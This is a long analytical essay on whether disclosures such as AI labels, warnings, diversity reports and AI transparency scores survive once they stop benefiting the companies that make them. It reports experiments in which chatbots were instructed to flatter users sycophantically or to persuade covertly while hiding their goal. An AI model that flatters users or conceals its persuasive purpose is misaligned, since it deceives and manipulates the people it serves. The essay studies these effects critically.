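Labels affect what people believe and do even less than they affect what people say about a source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

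The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no label, the AI label made no significant difference to that support. Its estimated effect was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect is probably small next to that of the message. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

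Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half of the sample, a line at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it.

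The AI label changed the American readers' beliefs about who wrote the message, but not their views on the policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, compared with about 95% of those who saw the AI label. Prior knowledge that the author was an AI therefore doesn't explain why the label had no effect on their policy views. Their response is reasonable if authorship has little bearing on the argument, since a sound case for paying student athletes is just as sound when an AI writes it.

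Authorship matters more for pictures, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if someone was there to take it. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of which had pictures made or altered with AI, and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Labels that read "AI-generated" or "Misleading" reduced belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations. But people who saw labels on some pictures also became slightly more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, an effect about a fifth as large. Since only half of the fakes had labels, this could have helped the others pass as real.

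An accurate AI label can even make readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. In a study in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight AI-written health posts, four true and four false, in the style of the social network Weibo. A red AI label made the true posts less credible and the false ones more credible. This may be because readers associate AI with objectivity, which makes false claims more believable, and with coldness, which makes good explanations less convincing. The result may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only eight posts and attitudes to AI are unusually favourable in China.

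### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more specific warning does more than a label that only identifies an AI. A sycophantic AI flatters and agrees with its users, even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

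One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people who saw them said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. But they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which the warnings did not change.

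The gap between trust and influence is less certain than the paper's title implies. The longer warning reduced people's trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.09. Only the effect on trust was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The 95% confidence interval for people's belief that they were right runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so the warning may have helped a little. The evidence is firmer for making amends, where the longer warning had an estimated effect of −0.01 and the confidence interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

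A warning that makes people less likely to return to a chatbot harms the company more clearly than it helps users. A company that cares only about its own benefit has no reason to show one, and a company that cares about its users might do better to change the chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label that identifies an AI with one that also reveals its purpose. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that represented a campaign for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, and to hide this goal.

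One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent AI label, modelled on what EU law now requires for chatbots. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
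| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label was practically equivalent to no disclosure. Most people here already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one.

Disclosing the purpose cut the persuasive effect roughly in half. People who saw the instructions found the conversation more manipulative, felt colder towards the chatbot and mentally argued against it more. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone did not hurt the campaign in these ways. A real campaign might lose even more by disclosing its purpose, because voters could leave the conversation immediately, while participants in the experiment had to stay for at least two rounds.

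We can't tell from these results how much of the damage came from the purpose and how much from the secrecy, because the third group learned both that the campaign wanted to persuade them and that it had ordered the chatbot to hide this. A campaign that gave no such order might face a smaller penalty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the disclosure could lose some of its effect as people get used to it.

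### Explanations and used cars

Other disclosures make people rely on an AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system used photographs and written specifications. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

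| What the researchers added | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments | Rose from 69.8% to 74.7% | Fell from 41.9% to 35.8% |
| Written explanations | Rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | Fell from 40.0% to 37.7% (not significant) |

The separate assessments made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Explanations made them follow right advice more often but did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice. Neither made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The separate assessments increased reliance when they agreed with each other, and people then overrode only 25% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. People took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its two assessments agreed.

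Following an AI more often helps people if the AI is usually right. Showing the separate assessments improved people's decisions by 4.9 percentage points when the advice was right and worsened them by 6.1 points when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the net gain is about 2 points, which is too small for the experiment to confirm. If the two effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear at an accuracy of about 55%, and at 40% the disclosure would make decisions about 1.7 points worse. But the disclosure would increase reliance in every case, so a company that wants its product used has a reason to offer it regardless of how accurate the AI is.

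### Do useful disclosures cost the discloser?

In the campaign experiment, the disclosure that most helped people resist covert persuasion also hurt the campaign most, while the label that made no difference did the campaign no harm. If this pattern held generally, companies that disclosed only for their own benefit would keep the useless disclosures and drop the useful ones. The other experiments only partly support this pattern.

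| Disclosure | Effect on recipients | Effect on the discloser |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a campaign chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | None found | None found |
| Campaign chatbot's purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | About half as much persuasion | Less influence and harsher judgement |
| Warning about flattery (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No reliable change in their view of the conflict | Less trust and fewer likely to return |
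| AI label on pictures (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | Less belief in labelled fakes, slightly more in other pictures | Less belief in what was posted |
| Traffic-light rating (Pfeuffer) | More trust in products with better ratings | A gain for good products and a loss for bad ones |
| Written explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | More correct decisions, but no better detection of errors | More reliance |

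The warning about flattery hurts whoever gives it without being clearly useful. The same may be true of labels on advertisements, which reduce clicks without telling buyers anything about the product itself. So the fact that a disclosure hurts the discloser doesn't prove that it is worth having. A disclosure can also be useful without hurting the discloser, because ratings and explanations can benefit both sides. For example, the buyer and the maker of a good fridge both gain if the buyer can see that it is good.

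The effect of a disclosure depends on whether the discloser's interests conflict with the audience's. A campaign succeeds when listeners change their minds, so anything that helps them resist must reduce its success. A flattering chatbot keeps its users partly by telling them they are right. In such cases an effective disclosure will almost inevitably harm the discloser, and a company-benefit reason will not sustain it unless silence would do more harm. A plain AI label on a chatbot could last for decades for company-benefit reasons alone, so we could not infer from its survival why the company shows it.

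Less persuasion may also not always help people. If the campaign's facts were correct, some of those who resisted may have missed a good reason to change their minds. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, but not whether they became better informed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that governments might want to use persuasive chatbots to inform the public, and that honestly disclosing this purpose could make those chatbots less persuasive too.

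### Does a null effect refute a duty to label?

If AI labels don't make messages less persuasive, one public-benefit reason for requiring them is much weaker. Gallegos and colleagues accept this and say that persuasion should not be the primary motivation for a labelling policy. They add that labels may have other uses they did not study, such as helping people decide what to read.

A duty to label is harder to refute in this way. A patient who would have agreed to an operation anyway is still entitled to hear its risks, so a surgeon could not justify withholding them by showing that informed patients consent just as often. Similarly, readers may be entitled to know that a program wrote a message, even if knowing doesn't change their opinion of the policy. An average can also hide people to whom the information matters. Among older readers in the American experiment, the message was about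 3 points less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one.

The evidence can still affect what the duty requires. Where nearly everyone knows they are talking to an AI, most people learn nothing from a label. The duty might protect only the 1% or 2% who are mistaken, though that would be 10,000 to 20,000 people for a chatbot with a million users. It would protect many more on a telephone line with a convincing artificial voice, where callers have fewer clues that they are talking to an AI.

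A null effect can also be a reason to demand more disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose. If so, a campaign owes people who talk to its chatbot a fair chance to recognise what the chatbot is for. A label that reads only "AI-generated" doesn't give them that chance, so the campaign could show it prominently to everyone and still wrong the people it was trying to persuade.

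## What happened to other corporate disclosures when they stopped paying?

AI developers have published system cards and safety frameworks for only a few years, so most of these disclosures have not had time to stop being useful to the company. Other kinds of corporate disclosure have a longer history. Some technology companies published figures on the sex and race of their staff for a decade before stopping, and listed companies were already abandoning their profit forecasts in the early 2000s.

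Histories like these can mislead, because people mostly remember the disclosures that ended. Suppose companies justify 90 disclosures by their own benefit and ten by duty, and then end a fifth of each kind. Someone who collects the endings will find 18 justified by benefit and two by duty, and may conclude that self-interest makes disclosures fragile, although the justification made no difference. Comparing companies that faced the same change, including some that kept disclosing, is more informative.

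### Workforce diversity reports

Since 1966, US companies with at least 100 employees have had to file an annual form, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work. The form shows how many men and women of each race work in each of ten job categories. The agency may not publish any single company's form (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*), and companies don't have to publish it either. A large company therefore can't plausibly claim to lack the figures, and it has already paid to compile them, so nearly all of the downside of publishing them comes from what other people do with them.

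Technology companies used to keep their workforce diversity figures private. In 2011, Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon were among 20 that declined to give CNN their figures, according to Gazetteer SF's *DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*. Google was the first to publish, in May 2014. Mendoza (2014) reported in *White and male, Google releases diversity data* that its workforce was 30% women, 3% Hispanic and 2% Black. Bock (2014), Google's head of personnel, wrote in *Getting to work on diversity at Google* that the company had been wrong to withhold the numbers, and that diversity problems are hard to address unless a company will "discuss them openly, and with the facts".

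On Bock's account, Google published the figures to help fix a problem. That is an instrumental reason, but one closest to public benefit, not profit. Bock did not mention the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who was pressing technology companies to hire more women and minorities. Two weeks earlier, a Google executive had told Jackson that the company could "do a lot better", according to Associated Press' *Google to release diversity data about workforce* (2014). Meta published its first report that June. Amazon waited until October, a month after Jackson had pressed it to publish.

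Later reasons for disclosure were more commercial. Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025) says disclosure was often a way to get good publicity and signal that a firm cared about fairness. Fortune (2022) cited an analysis by JUST Capital, a research group, in which companies that published their EEO-1 forms outperformed similar companies in the stock market by 2.4% in 2021. This is weak evidence that disclosure helped companies financially, since only about one in ten large companies published such data at the time, and those companies may have been doing well anyway. Campaigners also appealed to companies' self-interest. The *Workplace Equity Report* by As You Sow, a group that lobbies companies through their shareholders, describes publication as a signal that a company is serious about finding the best staff.

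Disclosure spread quickly after 2020 under pressure from investors. Morrison (2026), in *Board & Workplace Diversity*, reports what share of the companies in three overlapping stock indexes published EEO-1 data. The S&P 100 and S&P 500 cover very large US companies, and the Russell 1000 adds several hundred somewhat smaller ones.

| Year | S&P 100 | S&P 500 | Russell 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 5% | 2.8% |
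| 2022 | 95% | 66.2% | 38.9% |
| 2024 | 94% | 78.7% | 48.8% |
| 2025 | 62% | 57.2% | 35.8% |

The payoff from publication changed in stages. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in university admissions, which led companies to reconsider their own programmes. In December 2024, an appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule on board diversity. In January 2025, the new Trump administration ordered federal agencies to act against diversity programmes in private companies. Large investors also relaxed their demands. *DEI in Transition* (Jones and Marchis-Mouren, 2025), a report for the Conference Board, a business research group, notes that BlackRock and Vanguard dropped their formal diversity targets for boards. Companies that published now got less credit from investors and faced more risk of a lawsuit or a federal investigation.

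Google, Microsoft and Meta published no diversity reports in 2025. Among S&P 500 companies, the share disclosing how many women they had in management fell from 71.2% to 55.1% in a year, and the share disclosing how many women were on their boards fell from 90.5% to 60.4%, as HR Dive (2025) reports from the same study. In the Russell 3000, which includes much smaller companies, the share that gave no information about their directors' race rose from 14.1% to 54.7%. The management figures are less certain than the board figures because the Conference Board had workforce data from only 188 S&P 500 companies by mid-July.

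The decline seems to have continued in 2026. *Data Signal Selective Workforce Disclosure* (Morrison, 2026) found that, with about a third of the year's reports published, 62.2% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed the sex of their leaders, down from 86.0% in 2024, and 47.6% had disclosed their race, down from 72.5%. Companies that report early may differ from those that report late, so the final figures could be higher. As You Sow found that the number of Russell 1000 companies with public EEO-1 data fell from 450 in 2025 to 358 in 2026. That count probably understates the decline, because it includes companies that have released any of this data in the past five years. Some have left old figures on their websites with no plans to update them.

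Worsening figures did not cause any of this. Fortune (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2024, the share of Google's leaders who were Black rose from 2.6% to 5.1%, and the share who were women rose from 26.7% to 32.8%. Such a rise would have been good news for the company in 2014, but by 2025 the administration and conservative campaigners were using diversity reports to argue that companies discriminated to hire more women and minorities, so progress could count against a company. AI developers could face a similar reversal. A long list of tests for dangerous capabilities makes a developer look diligent this year, but after an accident a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same list to show that the developer knew of the danger.

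Google's stated reason still applied when it stopped publishing. In its 2024 report, 5.7% of its US staff were Black and 33.8% were women, so by the standard of Bock's post there was still a problem to discuss openly. Perhaps the stated reason was never the main motive, and Google had published mostly because Jackson and others were pressing it. Or perhaps the reason was sincere, but Google came to think that publication would do more harm than good. Ani Huang of the HR Policy Association argued in an interview for *‘DEI’ as a dirty word* (Stoller, 2025) that companies had found it most effective to continue diversity work within the law "by doing it quietly". If publication invites lawsuits that shut down a useful hiring programme, someone who values publication only for its effects has a reason to stop. A company that wants to avoid the lawsuits anyway would also find this argument convenient.

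Microsoft gave a different explanation for not publishing a new report. It had called its October 2024 report its "most global, transparent report yet". A year later, it told ESG Dive (2025) that it would replace the report with stories, videos and insights, which it considered "more dynamic and accessible". Readers can't use videos to work out whether the share of women among Microsoft's engineers has risen. Meta was more candid. Asked in January 2025 about future reports, a spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that it "all depends on the legal & policy landscape".

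Legal risk, rather than companies' reasons for publishing, could explain why some stopped. It is a more serious threat than lost sales, and even a company that felt a duty to publish might think that the threat of a federal investigation excused it. But the law didn't forbid publication, and many companies continued. Sixty of the S&P 100 released their EEO-1 data in 2025, while 24 that had done so the year before did not, according to Olson and Savage. Apple, Amazon and Nvidia also published diversity reports that year (HR Brew, 2025).

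The reasons companies gave in 2014 would not have helped anyone predict this split. Google published first and gave a public-spirited reason, but it did not publish in 2025. Amazon did, although it had been among the last to start and had done so under pressure. Federal contracts don't neatly explain the difference either, since both companies sell cloud computing to the government. The companies that kept publishing also retreated in other ways. Apple and Amazon have dropped their diversity criteria for choosing directors, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia removed the demographic figures and the whole diversity section from its 2026 annual filing to the securities regulator, according to Governance Intelligence.

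Companies that published fewer diversity figures often kept disclosing less contentious information. The share of S&P 500 companies that said which board committee oversees diversity rose from 72% to 79% in 2025. Critics can do little with a committee's name, and disclosing it may help a company show a court that it supervises its programmes properly. Companies have also kept collecting the figures internally, so the people who have lost access to them are mostly outsiders.

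The standard form may disappear too. In July 2026, the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the EEO-1 requirement. The agency's chair argued that the form is costly and may encourage employers to discriminate. Most of the 22 speakers at an August hearing opposed the proposal, according to *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection* (Savage and Olson, 2026). Companies have been able to publish their numbers at little cost because the law already required them to compile the data, and the results were comparable because every company used the same ten categories. Without the form, a company that still wanted to publish would have to pay for its own count and could choose categories that flattered it.

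### Quarterly earnings guidance

Many listed companies publish forecasts of their profits for the coming quarter, known as earnings guidance. Hardly anyone argues that investors have a right to these forecasts. Companies give them because they expect to benefit. McKinsey's *The misguided practice of earnings guidance* lists the expected benefits as better communication with financial markets, a steadier share price and a higher valuation. The consultancy found no evidence that frequent guidance steadied share prices or raised valuations. If that is right, many companies were wrong about those two benefits from the start. A disclosure that depends on its benefit to the company can therefore end when managers change their minds about that benefit, even if the benefit itself has stayed the same.

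*To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found that companies stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance mainly because they were performing poorly, with lower earnings, results below analysts' forecasts and lower expected profits. *Is silence golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2011) studied companies that publicly renounced quarterly guidance. An earlier version of the paper covers 96 that did so between October 2000 and January 2006. Their shares had already been performing poorly, and they lost another 4.8% on average in the three days around the announcement.

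Most companies that stopped giving earnings guidance did not announce or explain the change, according to a summary of Houston and colleagues' research from NYU Stern, where Lev taught. Those that did explain often said that they wanted investors to focus on long-term goals rather than the next quarter, or that earnings had become hard to predict. Both can be good reasons. Influential institutions were urging companies to drop guidance because it encouraged short-term thinking, and Britain dropped its compulsory quarterly reports for the same reason. *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia* notes that Coca-Cola stopped in 2002 although it met expectations with "enviable consistency", so bad results can't explain every case. But if concern for the long term were the usual motive, companies with good results should have stopped about as often as those with bad ones.

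Some companies also stop issuing guidance because they don't know what will happen. Many withdrew their guidance during the pandemic, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021) treated this as a similar but separate phenomenon. A company that withholds a forecast because it can't predict its sales during a lockdown isn't hiding anything.

The fall in share prices suggests that investors took the announcements as bad news, as the unravelling theory predicts, though some companies may have released poor results on the same day. This penalty probably helps keep other companies issuing guidance, which they tend not to stop once they have started. But *The Dog that Did Not Bark* found that share prices do not fully reflect what a lack of guidance implies, so even a market full of professional investors does not fully penalise silence. The 4.8% figure also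 comes only from companies that announced they were stopping, and a company that issues no forecast one quarter without announcing it gives investors no single day on which to react.

An AI developer that quietly leaves a safety test out of its next system card may face an even weaker penalty. Financial analysts follow listed companies' forecasts every quarter, but far fewer people are paid to compare one system card with the last.

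### Fat in salad dressing

*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses supermarket sales records to compare salad dressings before and after nutrition panels became compulsory in the US. In the early 1990s, food makers could generally choose whether to print a panel, unless they advertised a nutritional benefit. Many did not print one until a law passed in 1990 made panels compulsory on most packaged food from 1994.

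Salad dressing is close to an ideal case for unravelling. The maker knows how much fat is in the bottle, a nutrition panel costs very little to print, and a laboratory can check it. In theory, every maker except the one with the fattiest dressing should have disclosed. The low-fat dressings did carry panels, but most of the high-fat ones did not. The dressings without panels still differed considerably in fat, so buyers couldn't tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one.

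Once the panels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost market share. This suggests that some buyers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, because if they had, the new information would not have put them off. The fashion for low-fat food, which was at its height in the early 1990s, could explain part of the change, but it does less to explain why the unlabelled dressings had varied so much before.

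In this case, companies with good news disclosed it, while those with bad news stayed silent for years and still kept some of their customers. This shows how companies behave when their reason to disclose is their own benefit, disclosure is cheap, and nobody is exerting political pressure. It isn't an example of erosion, since no company broke a promise.

The comparison with AI is closest for measures that every company calculates in the same way, as food makers do with grams of fat, but few measures of an AI system's safety are standardized like this. A developer can change the questions in a test, the number of attempts the model gets or the threshold for passing, so two developers' scores may not be comparable even if both are honest. Compulsory nutrition panels also worked partly because the law fixed their contents.

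### Platform data and transparency reports

Social media companies used to let outsiders see a good deal of what happened on their platforms. In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were getting the most likes, shares and comments. Publishers used it to find popular stories, which helped Facebook by encouraging them to post there. Researchers and journalists used it to track false rumours and political propaganda. For some years, Facebook did not have to choose between its own interests and the public's.

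CrowdTangle became less beneficial to Facebook around the 2020 US election. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, used it to post daily lists of the Facebook links that drew the most engagement, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Some Facebook executives thought the lists were misleading, because a post can attract many comments without reaching many people. Their objection had merit, but publishing figures on reach as well would have been one remedy. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in 2022, and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the next presidential election.

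Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which it described as an improvement. The library includes data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how often people viewed a post, but only academic and non-profit researchers can apply for access, which shut out most newsrooms. The people who lost access included those who had embarrassed the company. Someone who looked only at the contents of the disclosure would have recorded this as progress, even though fewer people could see it. An AI developer could similarly give a fuller safety report to a few approved evaluators and a thinner one to the public. That could be the right decision if the full report would help attackers, so the change in audience doesn't by itself establish a bad motive.

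Twitter's retreat had more to do with money and new management. For years it had let researchers collect posts in bulk for free, and thousands of academic papers relied on them. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and ended free access early the next year, complaining that bots were abusing it. Wired reported that prices for large users would start at $42,000 a month. Disclosure had cost the company mostly the revenue it could have earned by selling the data. Almost no university department could afford that price, so the decision ended many research projects even though the data remained for sale.

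Twitter had also published regular transparency reports since 2012, with figures on government demands for user data and the removal of posts. It defended these on grounds close to principle, and in 2014 it sued the US government for the right to publish exact figures on national security requests, arguing that free speech protected them. Under Musk, the company, now called X, continued the case until the Supreme Court refused to hear it in January 2024. Yet X left most of its other figures unpublished during that time, and it released no full global transparency report between Musk's takeover and September 2024.

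A right to disclose, unlike a duty, lets a company stay silent, so the lawsuit shows less about X's commitment to its readers than it first seems to. Still, Twitter's earlier managers may well have been sincere about transparency, and then lost their jobs when the company changed hands. A company's reasons depend partly on who runs it, and a change of owner can end a disclosure even if its cost stays the same. X resumed reporting in 2024, which shows that a gap need not be permanent.

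Google and Meta kept publishing their reports on government demands throughout this period. These reports cost little to produce, and they mostly embarrass governments while presenting the company as the defender of its users. Meta did restrict CrowdTangle, which let outsiders find faults in Facebook itself. A company acting only for its own benefit would have made the same choices. But a company that sincerely believed its users had a right to know about government surveillance would also have kept the reports on government demands, so their survival doesn't show which kind of company Meta is.

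### Companies that kept disclosing

Companies that kept disclosing generally gave no better reasons than those that stopped. Good results are enough to explain the disclosures for low-fat dressings and much of the earnings guidance, and the reports on government demands cost little to produce and made the companies look good. It is harder to explain why some companies kept publishing diversity reports in 2025, because they faced most of the same political risk as Google and Microsoft. They may have judged the risk to be smaller, feared a reaction from their staff, or believed in what they were doing, but we can't tell which from their public statements.

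None of these companies had clearly said in advance that it owed people the information even if publishing it hurt the business. Their histories therefore support only one part of the erosion hypothesis, that disclosures made for the company's benefit tend to shrink when the benefit goes. They can't show whether companies that had accepted a duty to disclose would have continued for longer. Google's 2014 statement comes closest to testing a public-benefit reason. That disclosure continued for 11 years while conditions were favourable or tolerable, then ended within months of the change in government.

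Comparable statistics will be hard to get for AI. The diversity figures cover hundreds of companies that filled in the same form, so a researcher can be fairly sure that a fall of 20 percentage points is real. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each decides what to put in its system cards. To find out whether their disclosures have eroded, a researcher has to read each document and compare it with what the same company published or promised before.

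## Have AI companies become less transparent?

Several large AI companies have become less transparent, but the decline is smaller and less widespread than average transparency scores suggest. Researchers have tracked AI developers' disclosures since 2023, and most of their main findings are negative. Average scores on the best-known index fell by 17 points in 2025, four leading companies have weakened safety pledges, and companies often revise their safety frameworks without identifying every change.

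### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the annual index that Stanford HAI summarised. It scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about what the company has made public, and each yes earns one point.

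| Part of the index | Points available | Average score, 2025 | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 9.2 | How much computing power did the final training run use? |
| Model | 30 | 13.8 | Did the company test for risks before release and publish the results? |
| Downstream | 36 | 17.8 | How does the company enforce its rules for users? |

Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then see their scores and can correct them or add information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points that year.

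Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so an alarming test result earns as much as a reassuring one. All points count equally. Every company earns the point for publishing its terms of use, but none earns the point for reporting how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization.

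### The scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Nine companies appeared in both of the last two editions, and the changes for eight of them were:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
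| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points and finished on 66. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history.

Whether AI companies have become less transparent depends on the starting year. All six companies that have appeared in every edition scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. But compared with 2023, AI21 Labs, Amazon and Anthropic had gained at least ten points each, Google's score had hardly changed, and only Meta and OpenAI had fallen. Those two scored highest of the six in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

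Companies have also become less willing to take part in the index. The researchers ask them to fill in a report that answers every indicator. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies they contacted (74%) agreed, and in 2025, seven of 23 (30%) did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the centre that runs the index. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

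### Why the averages exaggerate the fall

Most of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies the index covered. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average. The four companies added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, while the companies that left had scored above average as a group.

The indicators also changed in 2025, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities simply as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

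Changes in how the researchers gathered information also affected both the earlier rise in scores and the later fall. In 2023, they searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to write their own reports, and each company made new information public on an average of nearly 17 indicators. In 2025, the researchers had to write the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. Reports by the researchers score about half as much as reports by companies, partly because outsiders can't find what a company has never published. Some of Mistral's 37-point fall may therefore reflect its refusal to write its own report, though a company that stops answering questions does tell the public less.

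### Disclosures that stopped

The strongest evidence that AI companies have become less transparent is that some answered questions in 2024 that they answered less fully, or not at all, in 2025. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of its training data, training compute, energy use and carbon emissions | None of these |
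| OpenAI | The company that supplied its computing power (Microsoft) | Nothing |
| Meta | Type and number of chips used in training | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number |
| Meta | The kinds of behaviour it trained its model to avoid | Nothing comparable for its new model, Llama 4 |
| Amazon | How it numbers new versions and warns customers of them | Only that each model has a "lifecycle stage" |

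The researchers also count Mistral's move from a flagship model with published weights to one without them, though this is a loss of openness rather than transparency. Some other losses are minor, such as information about who owns OpenAI's computers, which few outsiders use to make decisions. The loss of AI21 Labs' energy and emissions figures is more serious, because ten of the 13 companies now disclose none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training.

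Companies now explain more often why they are withholding something. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages. Google was more specific, arguing that a figure for training compute, combined with other technical details, could help competitors work out its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer it. Copying and security are two of the risks of disclosure that economic theory would lead us to expect. Wan and colleagues connect the lost disclosures to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market, where such risks are higher. Whether these losses could have been predicted from the reasons companies had earlier given for disclosing is a separate question.

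### Low scores, high scores and business customers

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern of scores. The first concerns Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five finished in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, the index gives them a self-interested reason to disclose, but only until their scores are no longer low enough to stand out.

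The second explanation is that scores reflect the priority each company gives to transparency. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so market conditions evidently neither force nor prevent disclosure. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't tell us why a company prioritizes transparency. A company may do so because transparency helps it sell products. Without separate evidence of a company's priorities, the explanation also comes close to restating its score.

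Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, which suggests that sales do matter. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 68. Companies that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests, whereas most people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday never ask where its training data came from. IBM appeals to business customers' concerns in its advertising, which warns that some rival models learned from pirated data.

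Self-reporting doesn't fully explain the gap. All four business suppliers wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and averaged only 36.

IBM may disclose more partly because it has less to lose, as well as more to gain. It estimated that one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million to build, which is little by the standards of the largest developers. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it. But selling to businesses doesn't guarantee transparency. Amazon scored 39, and one company declined to take part on the grounds that this kind of transparency did not suit a firm that sells to businesses.

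Even so, the two companies whose scores rose in 2025 both sell mainly to businesses. Benefit to the company can apparently sustain a disclosure as long as paying customers ask for the information. Companies may still drop information that customers don't ask for, which could be why AI21 Labs stopped publishing its energy use while keeping one of the highest scores in the index.

### Test results and system cards

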